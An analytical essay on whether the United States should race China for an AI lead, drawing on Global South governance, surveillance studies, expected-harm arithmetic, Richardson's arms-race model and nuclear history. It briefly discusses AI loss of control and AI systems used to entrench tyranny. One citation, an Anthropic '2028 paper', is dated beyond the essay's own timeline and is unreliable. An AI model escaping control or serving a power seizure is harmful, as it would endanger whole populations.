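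African governments have mostly stated their position through the African Union, whose *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) calls for AI that serves African development priorities. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, many of them backed a proposed $60 billion fund for African AI. They wanted the means to build and run more of the technology themselves, which addresses dependence more directly than a seat at the UN would.

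The AI Impact Summit (2026) ended with a declaration that had to accommodate all these governments' concerns. It supports affordable access to AI and says that humanity should share the benefits, but it gives no country a part in decisions about frontier models. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. An early list of 89 endorsers includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran and 12 African countries, but not Nigeria or South Africa. *AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, asks who will actually receive the "welfare for all" in the summit's motto.

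The UN offers a more regular forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, neither of which can bind governments. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's proposed members and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The dialogue first met in Geneva that July, where the panel presented its first assessment. Most of the Global South evidently wants some universal forum, but Paraguay's vote shows that support is not unanimous. Governments can also back a panel of experts without agreeing on what power it should have.

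### The replies

Defenders of a coalition say universal forums are too slow. The UN panel took about eleven months from its creation to its first assessment, which was quick for the UN. But Anthropic hopes for a lead of only 12 to 24 months, so much of that lead could pass before a forum working at that pace agreed on anything binding.

Ryan notes that talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work, and concludes that governments should start early on AI. The United States ended those talks by rejecting the draft, which also suggests that the leading country may be the main obstacle. Ryan would keep coalitions, and calls coordination among democracies "only the beginning". A small group could agree on urgent safety rules first, then open the work on standards to everyone else while its rules were still easy to change.

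Universal forums also include repressive states, which is a more serious problem for the argument about voice, because that argument is about people and the UN gives seats to governments. Iran and Myanmar both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but this gave Iranians and Burmese no say. Ryan's argument about risk still holds, since an engineered virus could kill people under any government, and inspectors may need even a repressive government's permission to enter its country. It is much harder to see why a government that jails dissidents should help write rules on AI surveillance. A universal body for catastrophic risks and a democratic one for civil liberties would address both concerns better than a single forum.

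Many governments in the Global South also want the deals on offer. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a "$200 billion boost" for India, which is smaller than the minister's figure but still large. The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, argues that most countries will never build frontier models and are instead racing to use AI in government. A minister whose country has overcrowded hospitals may reasonably prefer working software this year to a vote in Geneva. Critics can reply that a government may accept the only good offer without being content with its terms. But they should be careful about telling an elected government that it has misunderstood its own interests.

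Countries in the Global South increasingly have a choice of technology suppliers. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding the technology they supply to these countries. As long as these suppliers remain competitive, dependence on Washington is less dangerous than talk of a new colonialism implies.

China's government presents itself as the champion of countries that feel left out. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. A year later it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that might be based in Shanghai. In *Charting global governance for Ai*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Moustafa (2026) asks who will write the rules of the AI age and calls open-source AI a "counteroffensive".

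China has its own reasons for this. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Free models are a sensible way for weaker competitors to win users, and international limits on the leader would help Beijing most. The Chinese offer also reduces other countries' dependence more than it increases their say in how AI is developed. A Ugandan developer can adapt Qwen without permission, but had no more say in how Alibaba trained it than in how Anthropic trained Claude.

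A country that buys AI from both the United States and China has good reason to hope that neither wins. Their competition gives it cheaper models and better terms, and it could lose both if either gained a decisive lead. But if the safety researchers are right, the same competition makes a catastrophe more likely, and that country would share the danger despite having had no part in the decision to race.

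## The reply that authoritarian dominance would be worse

Defenders of a lead can concede that a race may be dangerous and that American leadership may be a form of hegemony. But they expect somebody to build the most powerful AI first, and they think a democracy would be a far less dangerous leader than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Amodei still held this view in November 2026, two months after calling for slower progress. He rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

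*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei, who expects a Chinese lead to go badly in one of two ways. Chinese developers might lose control of their AI, because they would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. On this view, American restraint might not even improve safety, since someone less careful would still build the dangerous system.

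Some critics accept part of this argument. Katzke and Futerman would prefer American world dominance to Chinese or Russian dominance, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. They disagree with Amodei about how likely Chinese dominance is and how much danger is worth accepting to prevent it.

### Repression without enforcers

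A dictator needs people to read letters, follow suspects and fire on crowds. These people cost money, and sometimes they refuse. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million, yet in October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig stood aside while some 70,000 people marched against the government.

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. A government could have AI systems listen to every phone call and pick out anyone who sounded disloyal. Unlike human enforcers, the systems would not need wages or have relatives among the people they policed.

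Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. The company writes that state security agencies there used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people at a scale "that humans alone could not achieve". But the campaign also required large numbers of police, camp guards and local officials. Xinjiang is therefore good evidence that AI makes enforcers more effective, but much weaker evidence that a government can do without them.

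The best independent evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), in which four economists compared political unrest across China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Their data included 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. After unrest, local public security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI, and local authorities bought more of the high-resolution cameras that supply it with images.

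It was harder to show that the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore studied weather that makes unrest more likely whatever equipment the police have. This weather led to less unrest in places that had already built up more police AI than in places with less. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes made no such difference, so the places with more police AI were probably not calmer just because they were richer or more modern.

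Agencies that had bought more of this AI also hired fewer police afterwards, and more of their staff worked at skilled desk jobs. This is the closest anyone has come to observing the substitution that Anthropic describes, and it supports the claim about cost. It does not show whether a government with AI could survive if its soldiers refused to shoot, because no government has yet had machines that could replace them. Beraja and his co-authors also caution that AI has not so far been the main source of China's stability.

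Repression also seems to have helped firms commercially. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, some of it for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. So it would be unwise to hope that dictatorship will stifle innovation and cause China to fall behind in AI.

### Exported surveillance

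Anthropic adds that Chinese exports have helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. The same four economists tested this in a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI in data from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China's sales leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, while American sales did not. These countries were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest.

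Political institutions also declined in the countries that bought Chinese camera systems during unrest. But the cameras may not have caused the decline, since a government that is dismantling its courts may buy cameras as part of the same effort. Elections did not deteriorate in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is sceptical of the export argument. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he quotes two scholars of internet governance who compare it with the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and the scholars doubt that Chinese technology will make governments repressive if they are not already inclined to be. The finding about mature democracies fits their view. Weak democracies are more worrying, because some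 of their leaders are inclined to be repressive and lack only the means.

China is not their only supplier, either. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the economists' sample made 8.5 deals for surveillance AI, of which 2.2 were with Chinese exporters and 0.8 with American ones. If Chinese companies had sold nothing, some of these governments would probably have bought elsewhere.

This evidence has a larger weakness as an argument for a lead. China already has facial recognition, which is old technology by the standards of AI, and a two-year American lead would not take it away from the police in Xinjiang. Even in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, new American capabilities reach China a year or two later. A lead might delay the next improvement in repression inside China, but the main thing it could prevent is an authoritarian government dominating other countries. The studies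 of cameras and protests provide little evidence about how likely that is.

### Whether such rule could become permanent

Amodei fears such a regime partly because of how long it would last. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote in January 2026, in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*. Past dictatorships have ended when soldiers changed sides, the ruling group split, a ruler died without an agreed successor, or a foreign power defeated them. AI enforcers would not change sides, AI surveillance might catch plotters inside the ruling group before they acted, and a regime that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

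The regime would be permanent only if it blocked every one of these ways it could end. Succession looks like the hardest to block, because rulers would still die, and a machine police force that obeys one man does not settle who inherits it. The regime would also have to keep control of its AI for as long as it lasted, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for even a single model.

Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI will remain an obedient tool of the state. This is not quite fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes allows for both possibilities. But the more likely Chinese developers are to lose control of a superintelligence, the less likely the CCP is to use one to rule forever.

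A tyranny that lasted a hundred years would still be terrible. Its length matters mainly when comparing it with human extinction, because people can recover from a tyranny that ends.

### Comparing the two dangers

The defenders' argument compares the risk of authoritarian dominance with the risk of loss of control. Here *w* is the harm from authoritarian dominance, on a scale where the harm from loss of control is 1. If *w* is 0.5, for example, authoritarian dominance is half as bad as loss of control.

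Suppose that the United States holds back, and that this leaves a 30% chance of authoritarian dominance and a 5% chance of loss of control. The expected harm is 0.30*w* + 0.05. If it races instead, the chance of authoritarian dominance falls to 10% but the chance of loss of control rises to 15%, so the expected harm is 0.10*w* + 0.15. Racing is better if it does less harm, which means that 0.20*w* must be more than 0.10. In words, racing is better only if

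The reply that authoritarian dominance would be worse supports a lead-then-share strategy if the strategy reduces the chance of authoritarian dominance by enough that this reduction, multiplied by how bad that outcome is relative to loss of control, is greater than the increase in the chance of loss of control.

With these numbers, racing wins if authoritarian dominance is more than half as bad as loss of control. All the percentages are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

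| Illustration | Chance of authoritarian dominance, holding back → racing | Chance of loss of control, holding back → racing | Racing is better if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% → 10% | 5% → 15% | 0.5 |
| Racing makes developers much more careless | 30% → 10% | 5% → 30% | 1.25 |
| Racing does little to prevent dominance | 30% → 25% | 5% → 15% | 2 |
| The leader spends its lead on caution | 30% → 10% | 5% → 8% | 0.15 |
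| A careless rival would build the system anyway | 30% → 10% | 15% → 12% | any value |

People dispute every input. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton as someone with an extreme view of *w*, which he put close to 0 in effect. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. A government that cares only about its own survival would set *w* at 1, since it would not survive either outcome. Someone could put it above 1 if they thought that endless tyranny would be worse than extinction, or that people might survive a loss of control in tolerable conditions.

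The 30% depends partly on whether China would race regardless of what Washington did, and partly on how much ground the United States would lose by being careful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, equivalent to a lead of one or two years. If that is right, American companies could take many precautions and still stay ahead. "Holding back" would then be much less risky than in the starting example, and racing would bring less benefit.

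Critics and defenders disagree most sharply about how much racing raises the chance of loss of control, because they have different races in mind. Tegmark and the other safety researchers imagine developers who cut corners to stay ahead, as in the second row of the table. Amodei imagines something closer to the fourth row. By September 2026, he thought that AI's ability to build its own successors could grow faster than people's ability to control it, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He would have American companies slow down, but, as Bauschard notes, by no more than their lead over China. This is the best version of the defenders' case, but it holds only if getting and keeping the lead does not sacrifice the safety that the lead is supposed to provide.

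### The possibility that nobody dominates

The formula compares an American race only with American restraint. It leaves out restraint by both countries, which Katzke and Futerman favour, and a world in which neither gets far enough ahead to rule the other, which the journalist Sebastian Mallaby has defended. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Mallaby suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising, because the United States, the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, did so when no other country had them.

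Defenders doubt that such a balance would last. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a small lead could grow until the other side could not catch up. Amodei has also warned that a stable balance could leave the world divided into blocs, with each autocracy free to repress its own people. That is a drawback of a balance of power, but it is not clear that an American lead would avoid it unless the United States used the lead to change how China is governed, which Beijing would fight hard to prevent.

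A better reply is that a joint agreement may not be achievable. Suppose a working agreement would cut the chance of each disaster to 5%, while a failed attempt would leave the United States with the 30% and 5% of the starting example. If the two disasters are equally bad and each counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.10 under the agreement, 0.25 from racing and 0.35 after a failed attempt. Trying for the agreement is then better than racing if it has more than a 40% chance of success. If the United States could detect a failure early and start racing then, trying would be better even with a much lower chance of success.

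Amodei now wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments while keeping export controls in place throughout. That coordination is the final step of his September plan, and it would go only as far as those governments will cooperate and inspectors can check that they comply. In November he also welcomed a hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

### Power seized at home

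Anthropic's point about enforcers also applies to democracies. A president who refused to leave office after losing an election would need soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems that carried out every order would remove that need in the United States just as they would in China. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI cuts the cost and labour of surveillance, and warns that practices such as expanding surveillance networks are not confined to authoritarian regimes.

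For this reason, Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They doubt that anyone could work out how to build such a system in a hurried, secret project. If nobody could, they write, the best Americans could hope for would be "enlightened despotism".

A company might also misuse its power. In his January essay, Amodei called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after governments, because they own large data centres, understand the models best and could manipulate millions of users. Karpf (2026) accepts this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and asks why anyone should entrust Amodei with so much power. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public.

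The calculation should include these dangers. If a seizure of power at home would be as bad as Chinese dominance, and racing makes such a seizure 5 percentage points more likely, racing reduces the total chance of tyranny by 15 points instead of 20. Racing is then worth it only if *w* is above two-thirds. If the increase is 10 points, *w* has to be above 1.

Amodei proposes to restrain the leader as well as arm it. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and he wants more than a handful of people to have to agree before anyone can use an army of drones. His September plan would put independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic has begun to admit them. These measures are sensible, but evaluators who check a company's safety practices could do little to stop a president from misusing AI. The legislation he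 proposed in November was still an early outline, and the models that worry him were advancing faster than ever.

American democracy might also fail later, and a lasting lead would pass to whoever governed next. A country with a 1% chance each year of turning authoritarian would have about a 40% chance of doing so at some point in 50 years. The longer the lead lasted, the more likely an American autocrat would be to inherit it. That autocrat would have the same power that makes the strategy's defenders fear permanent rule from Beijing.

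Defenders can reply that they would rather rely on a democracy that might fail than on a dictatorship that already exists. Americans can vote a government out, sue it and read criticism of it in the press, so they have a chance to stop an abuse before it becomes permanent. This is a good reason to prefer the United States if the world must have one dominant power, but a weaker reason to try to create one.

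### From a lead to domination

Some critics object that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that the rest of the world should worry about whether that government is aggressive toward them. A government can run a brutal police state and leave its neighbours alone, and elected governments have invaded other countries.

Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told the US Senate in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the CCP wants "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies and supply chains. He said its "dual circulation" policy would make China independent of other countries while making them dependent on it. If he is right, Beijing has ambitions well beyond its borders. But making other countries dependent is different from conquering them, and it is close to what Anthropic hopes to achieve by selling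 American chips and models abroad.

Defenders also answer that a government able to disarm every rival might decide to do so, whatever it wanted before. Realists such as Waltz would agree, but they would apply the same reasoning to the United States.

Whichever country leads in AI would still have to turn that lead into power over others. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, since one country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories and vehicles. To field drones, a country with a better model also needs minerals, factories and trained troops. He argues that what matters is a specific gap, such as the ability to attack a rival's weapons in ways the rival cannot detect or repair.

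Ding expects countries to be slow to turn AI into military power, whereas Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Ding has found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than the United States. Chinese businesses, for example, have adopted cloud computing at only half the American rate.

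One of Ding's readers complained that he had barely considered how fast AI might improve once it could improve itself. That objection has grown stronger since the summer of 2026, because AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI. Software can also spread much faster than electrical wiring. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and reported that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to find ways into American infrastructure. Ding sees some merit in this argument, since Chinese rules might require companies to report such flaws to the state, but he is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

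Chhabra's testimony lets defenders use Bauschard's point about factories. Chhabra said that China's manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's, and that China could build over 200 times as many ships. If Chinese models were as good as American ones, China's industrial advantage might decide the contest, so the United States may need better AI just to keep the balance. But this argument only supports a lead large enough to offset America's smaller industry, which is a more modest aim than Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage.

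How quickly a lead in AI turns into power also affects the risks of racing. If it happens slowly, a Chinese lead is less frightening, and the United States has time to respond without a reckless race. If a lead would quickly be decisive, defenders are right to dread a Chinese victory, but an American bid for the lead is also more likely to start a war. Anyone who raises the 30% in the example because leads are decisive should therefore also raise their estimate of the risks of racing.

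## Whether earlier weapons leads provoked rivals

Critics point out that Stalin rushed to build an atomic bomb after America used one, and they expect China to react the same way to an American lead in AI. Defenders point to states that kept arming after their rivals stopped. Each side can easily miss the other's point, because a state can react strongly to its rival and also want weapons for its own reasons.

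### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down a model that keeps the two apart. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two states, then:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states add arms. The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure "fatigue", or how much a state's existing arms slow its buying of more. The terms *g* and *h*, which Richardson called grievances, cover whatever would make a state arm even if its rival had no arms.

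Suppose *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.5, and *g* and *h* are 1. Both states then settle at 2. If the first state's own drive *g* rises to 2, it settles at about 3.33 and its rival at about 2.67, even though the rival's own drive *h* has not changed. If the rival does not react at all (*l* = 0), it stays at 1 whatever the first state does.

Stronger reactions make a large difference. With *k* and *l* at 0.9, both states' arms start at 10, and the same rise in *g* takes them to about 15.3 and 14.7. Once *kl* is larger than *ab*, their arms grow without limit.

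Critics of a bid for the AI lead are in effect saying that *l* is large, while someone who thinks China will race regardless is saying that *h* is large and *l* is small. The two cases can look the same from outside, because a rival with *l* = 0 and *h* = 2.67 also ends up at 2.67.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that two states may arm at the same time because each is responding to a third, or because each has a powerful arms industry. He reports that most surveys find little evidence that Richardson-type equations fit military spending over time. The equations were a better fit for India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997, but that pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

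Fearon also objects that the states in Richardson's model react automatically rather than making decisions. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Historians can at least examine what governments knew when they made their decisions and what they did next.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear chain reactions before the war, and in 1941 two of them calculated that a bomb might need only 10 kilograms of uranium. The German invasion stopped this work. That October a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the Soviet government did not act on it. The historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the army was busy defending Moscow and that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the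 secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, including news of German work.

Defenders can fairly say that Soviet atomic research and espionage began years before any American bomb existed. But the Soviet effort was also partly a response to rivals' work. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that secret reports about the British and American projects led the Kremlin to take more interest in its own physicists.

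The Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. In May of that year, its leaders asked for only 400 more at the main laboratory. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of Holloway's book (1995), Stalin and Beria knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by then but felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test their bomb.

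On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria and made the bomb the state's first priority. He told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to spare no expense, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, most in mining and construction.

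Stalin's response to Hiroshima is about as clear a reaction as history offers, but it is better evidence of what a rival does after a shocking demonstration than of what it does when it hears of a project. He had known about the American research for years without hurrying. Holloway also thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if President Truman had been frank with him beforehand. If so, Hiroshima affected only how fast the Soviet Union got the bomb.

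Stalin's behaviour also suggests that strength may not bring a rival to terms. He feared that Washington would use the bomb to get its way in diplomacy, though he did not expect an American attack and thought the next big war was 20 or 30 years away. He became more stubborn to show that he could not be intimidated, and he rejected the Baruch Plan, the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design Soviet hydrogen bombs and later became a dissident, still thought when he wrote his memoirs that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

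Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by the nuclear industry veteran Arkadii Kruglov, says that the pressure for quick results led Soviet managers to neglect their workers' health and safety and to damage the environment. A leader that frightens its rival into a crash programme may therefore make that rival less careful as well as faster.

### The missile gap

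In the late 1950s the United States reacted to a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about its missiles, and American intelligence forecast that it might have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead.

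The United States kept building anyway, until it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then Johnson, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The episode supports the critics because it suggests that governments arm against what they imagine their rivals have, and a rival's AI is even harder to assess than its missiles.

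The American buildup was only partly a reaction, though. In Richardson's terms, *g* was large as well as *k*. Washington settled on 1,000 Minutemen well after the photographs had disproved the gap. The air force had wanted far more, and Congress would have resisted a much smaller number.

The Soviet Union was slow to respond to the real American lead. By Holloway's account, the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons by 1960, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many for most of the decade. Soviet leaders decided they had to match American numbers only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They thought the Americans would not treat them as equals without the extra weapons, for which they had no particular targets in mind.

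The American nuclear lead helped to start the Soviet build-up, but giving up that lead did not stop it. The American stockpile began to shrink in the late 1960s, while the Soviet one kept growing, overtook it, and reached an estimated 40,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained that the Soviet Union built when the United States built and also when it cut.

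### Biological weapons after 1969

Biological weapons are the defenders' best example. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up America's biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly and greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992.

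The Soviet programme did not shrink after 1969, as it should have if American weapons had been driving it. The programme is also hard to explain as deterrence, because a weapon kept secret cannot deter anyone. The push for it was partly domestic. Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West in genetics, and some won money for their field by telling the leadership that the research could produce new weapons.

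Critics can partly answer this by noting that some Soviet officials may have been racing against an American programme that had closed, much as the Americans had raced against missiles that Khrushchev never built. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the American programme was still running in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later argued that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information. The 1972 treaty had no inspections that could have corrected it. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on restraint that a rival cannot check, but weaker evidence about restraint that a rival can check.

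### The hydrogen bomb

Historians still disagree about Truman's decision in January 1950 to press ahead with the hydrogen bomb. American work on it had gone slowly between 1946 and 1949, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and the first Soviet atomic test set off the debate about speeding it up. The decision was therefore partly a reaction to the United States losing a lead.

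Soviet scientists reported in 1946 that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible. In 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the Manhattan Project, told Moscow about American ideas for one, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study designs. In the summer of 1949 the scientists recommended going ahead, but Beria was preoccupied with the atomic test and did nothing.

Truman's announcement prompted the Soviet Union to act. The Russian weapons physicist Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Beria's committee took up the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build one. Beria told Stalin in a covering letter that this would be difficult and expensive, but that the country needed the bomb because the Americans were going to have it.

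An essay in The New York Review of Books, written before the archives opened, argued the opposite. It found no sign that Stalin or his scientists had ever hesitated, and concluded that Truman's decision alone did not lead to hydrogen bombs. The later evidence fits this reasonably well. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so it made sense for Beria to finish the atomic bomb first, and he might have turned to the hydrogen bomb in 1950 even without Truman's announcement. The announcement probably brought the Soviet decision forward, but it is hard to say by how much.

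Some of Truman's critics think he could have continued theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb and started a full programme only if the United States detected a Soviet test. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, had a yield of about 400 kilotons. The United States had already tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, so waiting until then would not necessarily have left it weaker. The risk was that the Soviet Union would follow with a more powerful design before the United States could catch up.

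A leader's success can frighten its rivals into working faster, and it also shows them which problems are worth working on. Soviet scientists were stuck until a huge American test in March 1954 convinced them that an efficient design existed. They already knew that two of their own approaches could not have produced such an explosion, so they concentrated on a two-stage bomb and worked out its principle within weeks. They tested the bomb in November 1955.

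### What the statistics say about arms races and war

Political scientists have larger samples, but mostly for a different question, which is whether arms races lead to war. A teaching post by the political scientist Miller (2025) reproduces results from Michael Wallace, Paul Diehl and Susan Sample, and adds a new test on 2,324 confrontations between rival states. Each study compares disputes that followed a mutual arms build-up with disputes that did not:

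| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Share that became wars | Other disputes | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 28 | 82% | 71 | 4% |
| Diehl (1983) | 13 | 23% | 73 | 12% |
| Sample (1997) | 53 | 26% | 204 | 8% |
| Miller (2025) | 95 | 21% | 2,229 | 8% |

Wallace's result was almost certainly wrong. He never published his measure of arms races, Diehl could not reproduce it, and most of his wars came from splitting the two world wars into many pairs of countries. The difference in Diehl's own figures is small enough to be due to chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried several measures and several lists of disputes. The link between arming and war held each time, even with the controversial pairs from the world wars excluded.

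Miller finds a similar result in a larger sample, although he warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished. The risk of war seems to be two or three times as high with an arms race as without one. Still, about four in five disputes that followed an arms race ended without a war, and 180 of the 200 wars in Miller's data had no mutual build-up before them.

These figures can't show that arms races cause wars, since governments also arm because they expect to fight. They also can't show how often a lead frightens a rival into arming and how often the rival gives up instead. The studies count only mutual build-ups as arms races, so a rival that saw it was outmatched and gave up would appear among the "other disputes".

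### From bombs to a commercial technology

Unlike atomic bombs, AI has a commercial market, so Chinese companies would develop it even if Washington had no strategy. This makes *h* large from the start, and rapid progress in Chinese AI is not by itself a sign of provocation. A better sign would be the government starting to treat an existing line of research as a national emergency, as Stalin did in August 1945.

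Commercial products also spread information faster than bomb tests did. Soviet scientists had to infer from an explosion that a better design existed. AI companies publish their models' scores and sell access to them, so a rival soon learns what is possible. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. A company's commercial lead may therefore shrink even if it alarms nobody.

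Export controls on advanced chips have a precedent in uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to keep the world's uranium supply under Western control, and in December 1945 he claimed to control about 90% of it. The Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would get enough, but once uranium became a priority, Soviet prospectors found large deposits in East Germany and elsewhere. Advanced chips are much harder to obtain, because a country has to learn to manufacture them, which may take many years.

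Richardson's model can illustrate when controls would leave a rival weaker than it was before the leader's bid. In the earlier example, where *g* has risen to 2, controls that make AI expensive enough to double the rival's *b* would bring it down to about 1.14, from the 2 it started with. But if the controls also anger the rival enough to raise *h* from 1 to 2.5, it returns to 2, and any larger rise in *h* leaves it stronger than before the bid. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who agree that controls slow China down can still disagree about whether they are wise.

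The model may be a poor guide if AI speeds up its own development. Smith notes that when a technology has increasing returns, meaning each advance makes the next one easier, an arms race can settle at more than one level, and arms control might then move both states from a high level to a low one. Such technologies also strengthen whichever state is ahead, which gives weaker states a reason to look for other ways to fight. With AI, they might sabotage the leader's data centres instead of building more of their own.

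Rendall and colleagues point out that past arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war, but that losing control of the technology itself is a new danger with AI. Stalin and Truman worried about each other's bombs, but neither had to worry that his own would act independently. If leaders came to believe in that danger, they might hold back where earlier leaders rushed. We cannot tell from the weapons cases whether they would, because no government in them faced that choice.

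## Whether China would race regardless of American conduct

Some supporters of a race accept that it could provoke China but think it worthwhile anyway. According to the LessWrong essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, more of them argue that China would race whatever the United States did, so diplomacy would achieve nothing. If they are right, the critics' main objection is much weaker, because an American bid for the lead cannot provoke a race that would happen anyway.

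People on both sides tend to run three claims together:

- China wants to lead the world in AI.
- China is racing to superintelligence.
- China's pace depends on what the United States does.

A subsidy for chip factories is evidence for the first claim but hardly for the second. Even if Beijing started a crash programme to build superintelligence, it might be responding to Washington, so the programme would not show that Beijing would have started one anyway.

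Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing to AGI if the main purpose of its AI policy is to get there before anyone else. Such a state has reason to avoid rules that slow its own companies and to try to slow its rivals.

### Ambitions older than the export controls

China set up its first "big fund" for the chip industry in 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published a year later, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That autumn Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the "intelligentization" of the armed forces, which means using AI in weapons, planning and command.

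Washington imposed its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, so they cannot have caused China's earlier efforts in AI. China would compete in AI even if the United States had no strategy, and the critics discussed here don't deny it.

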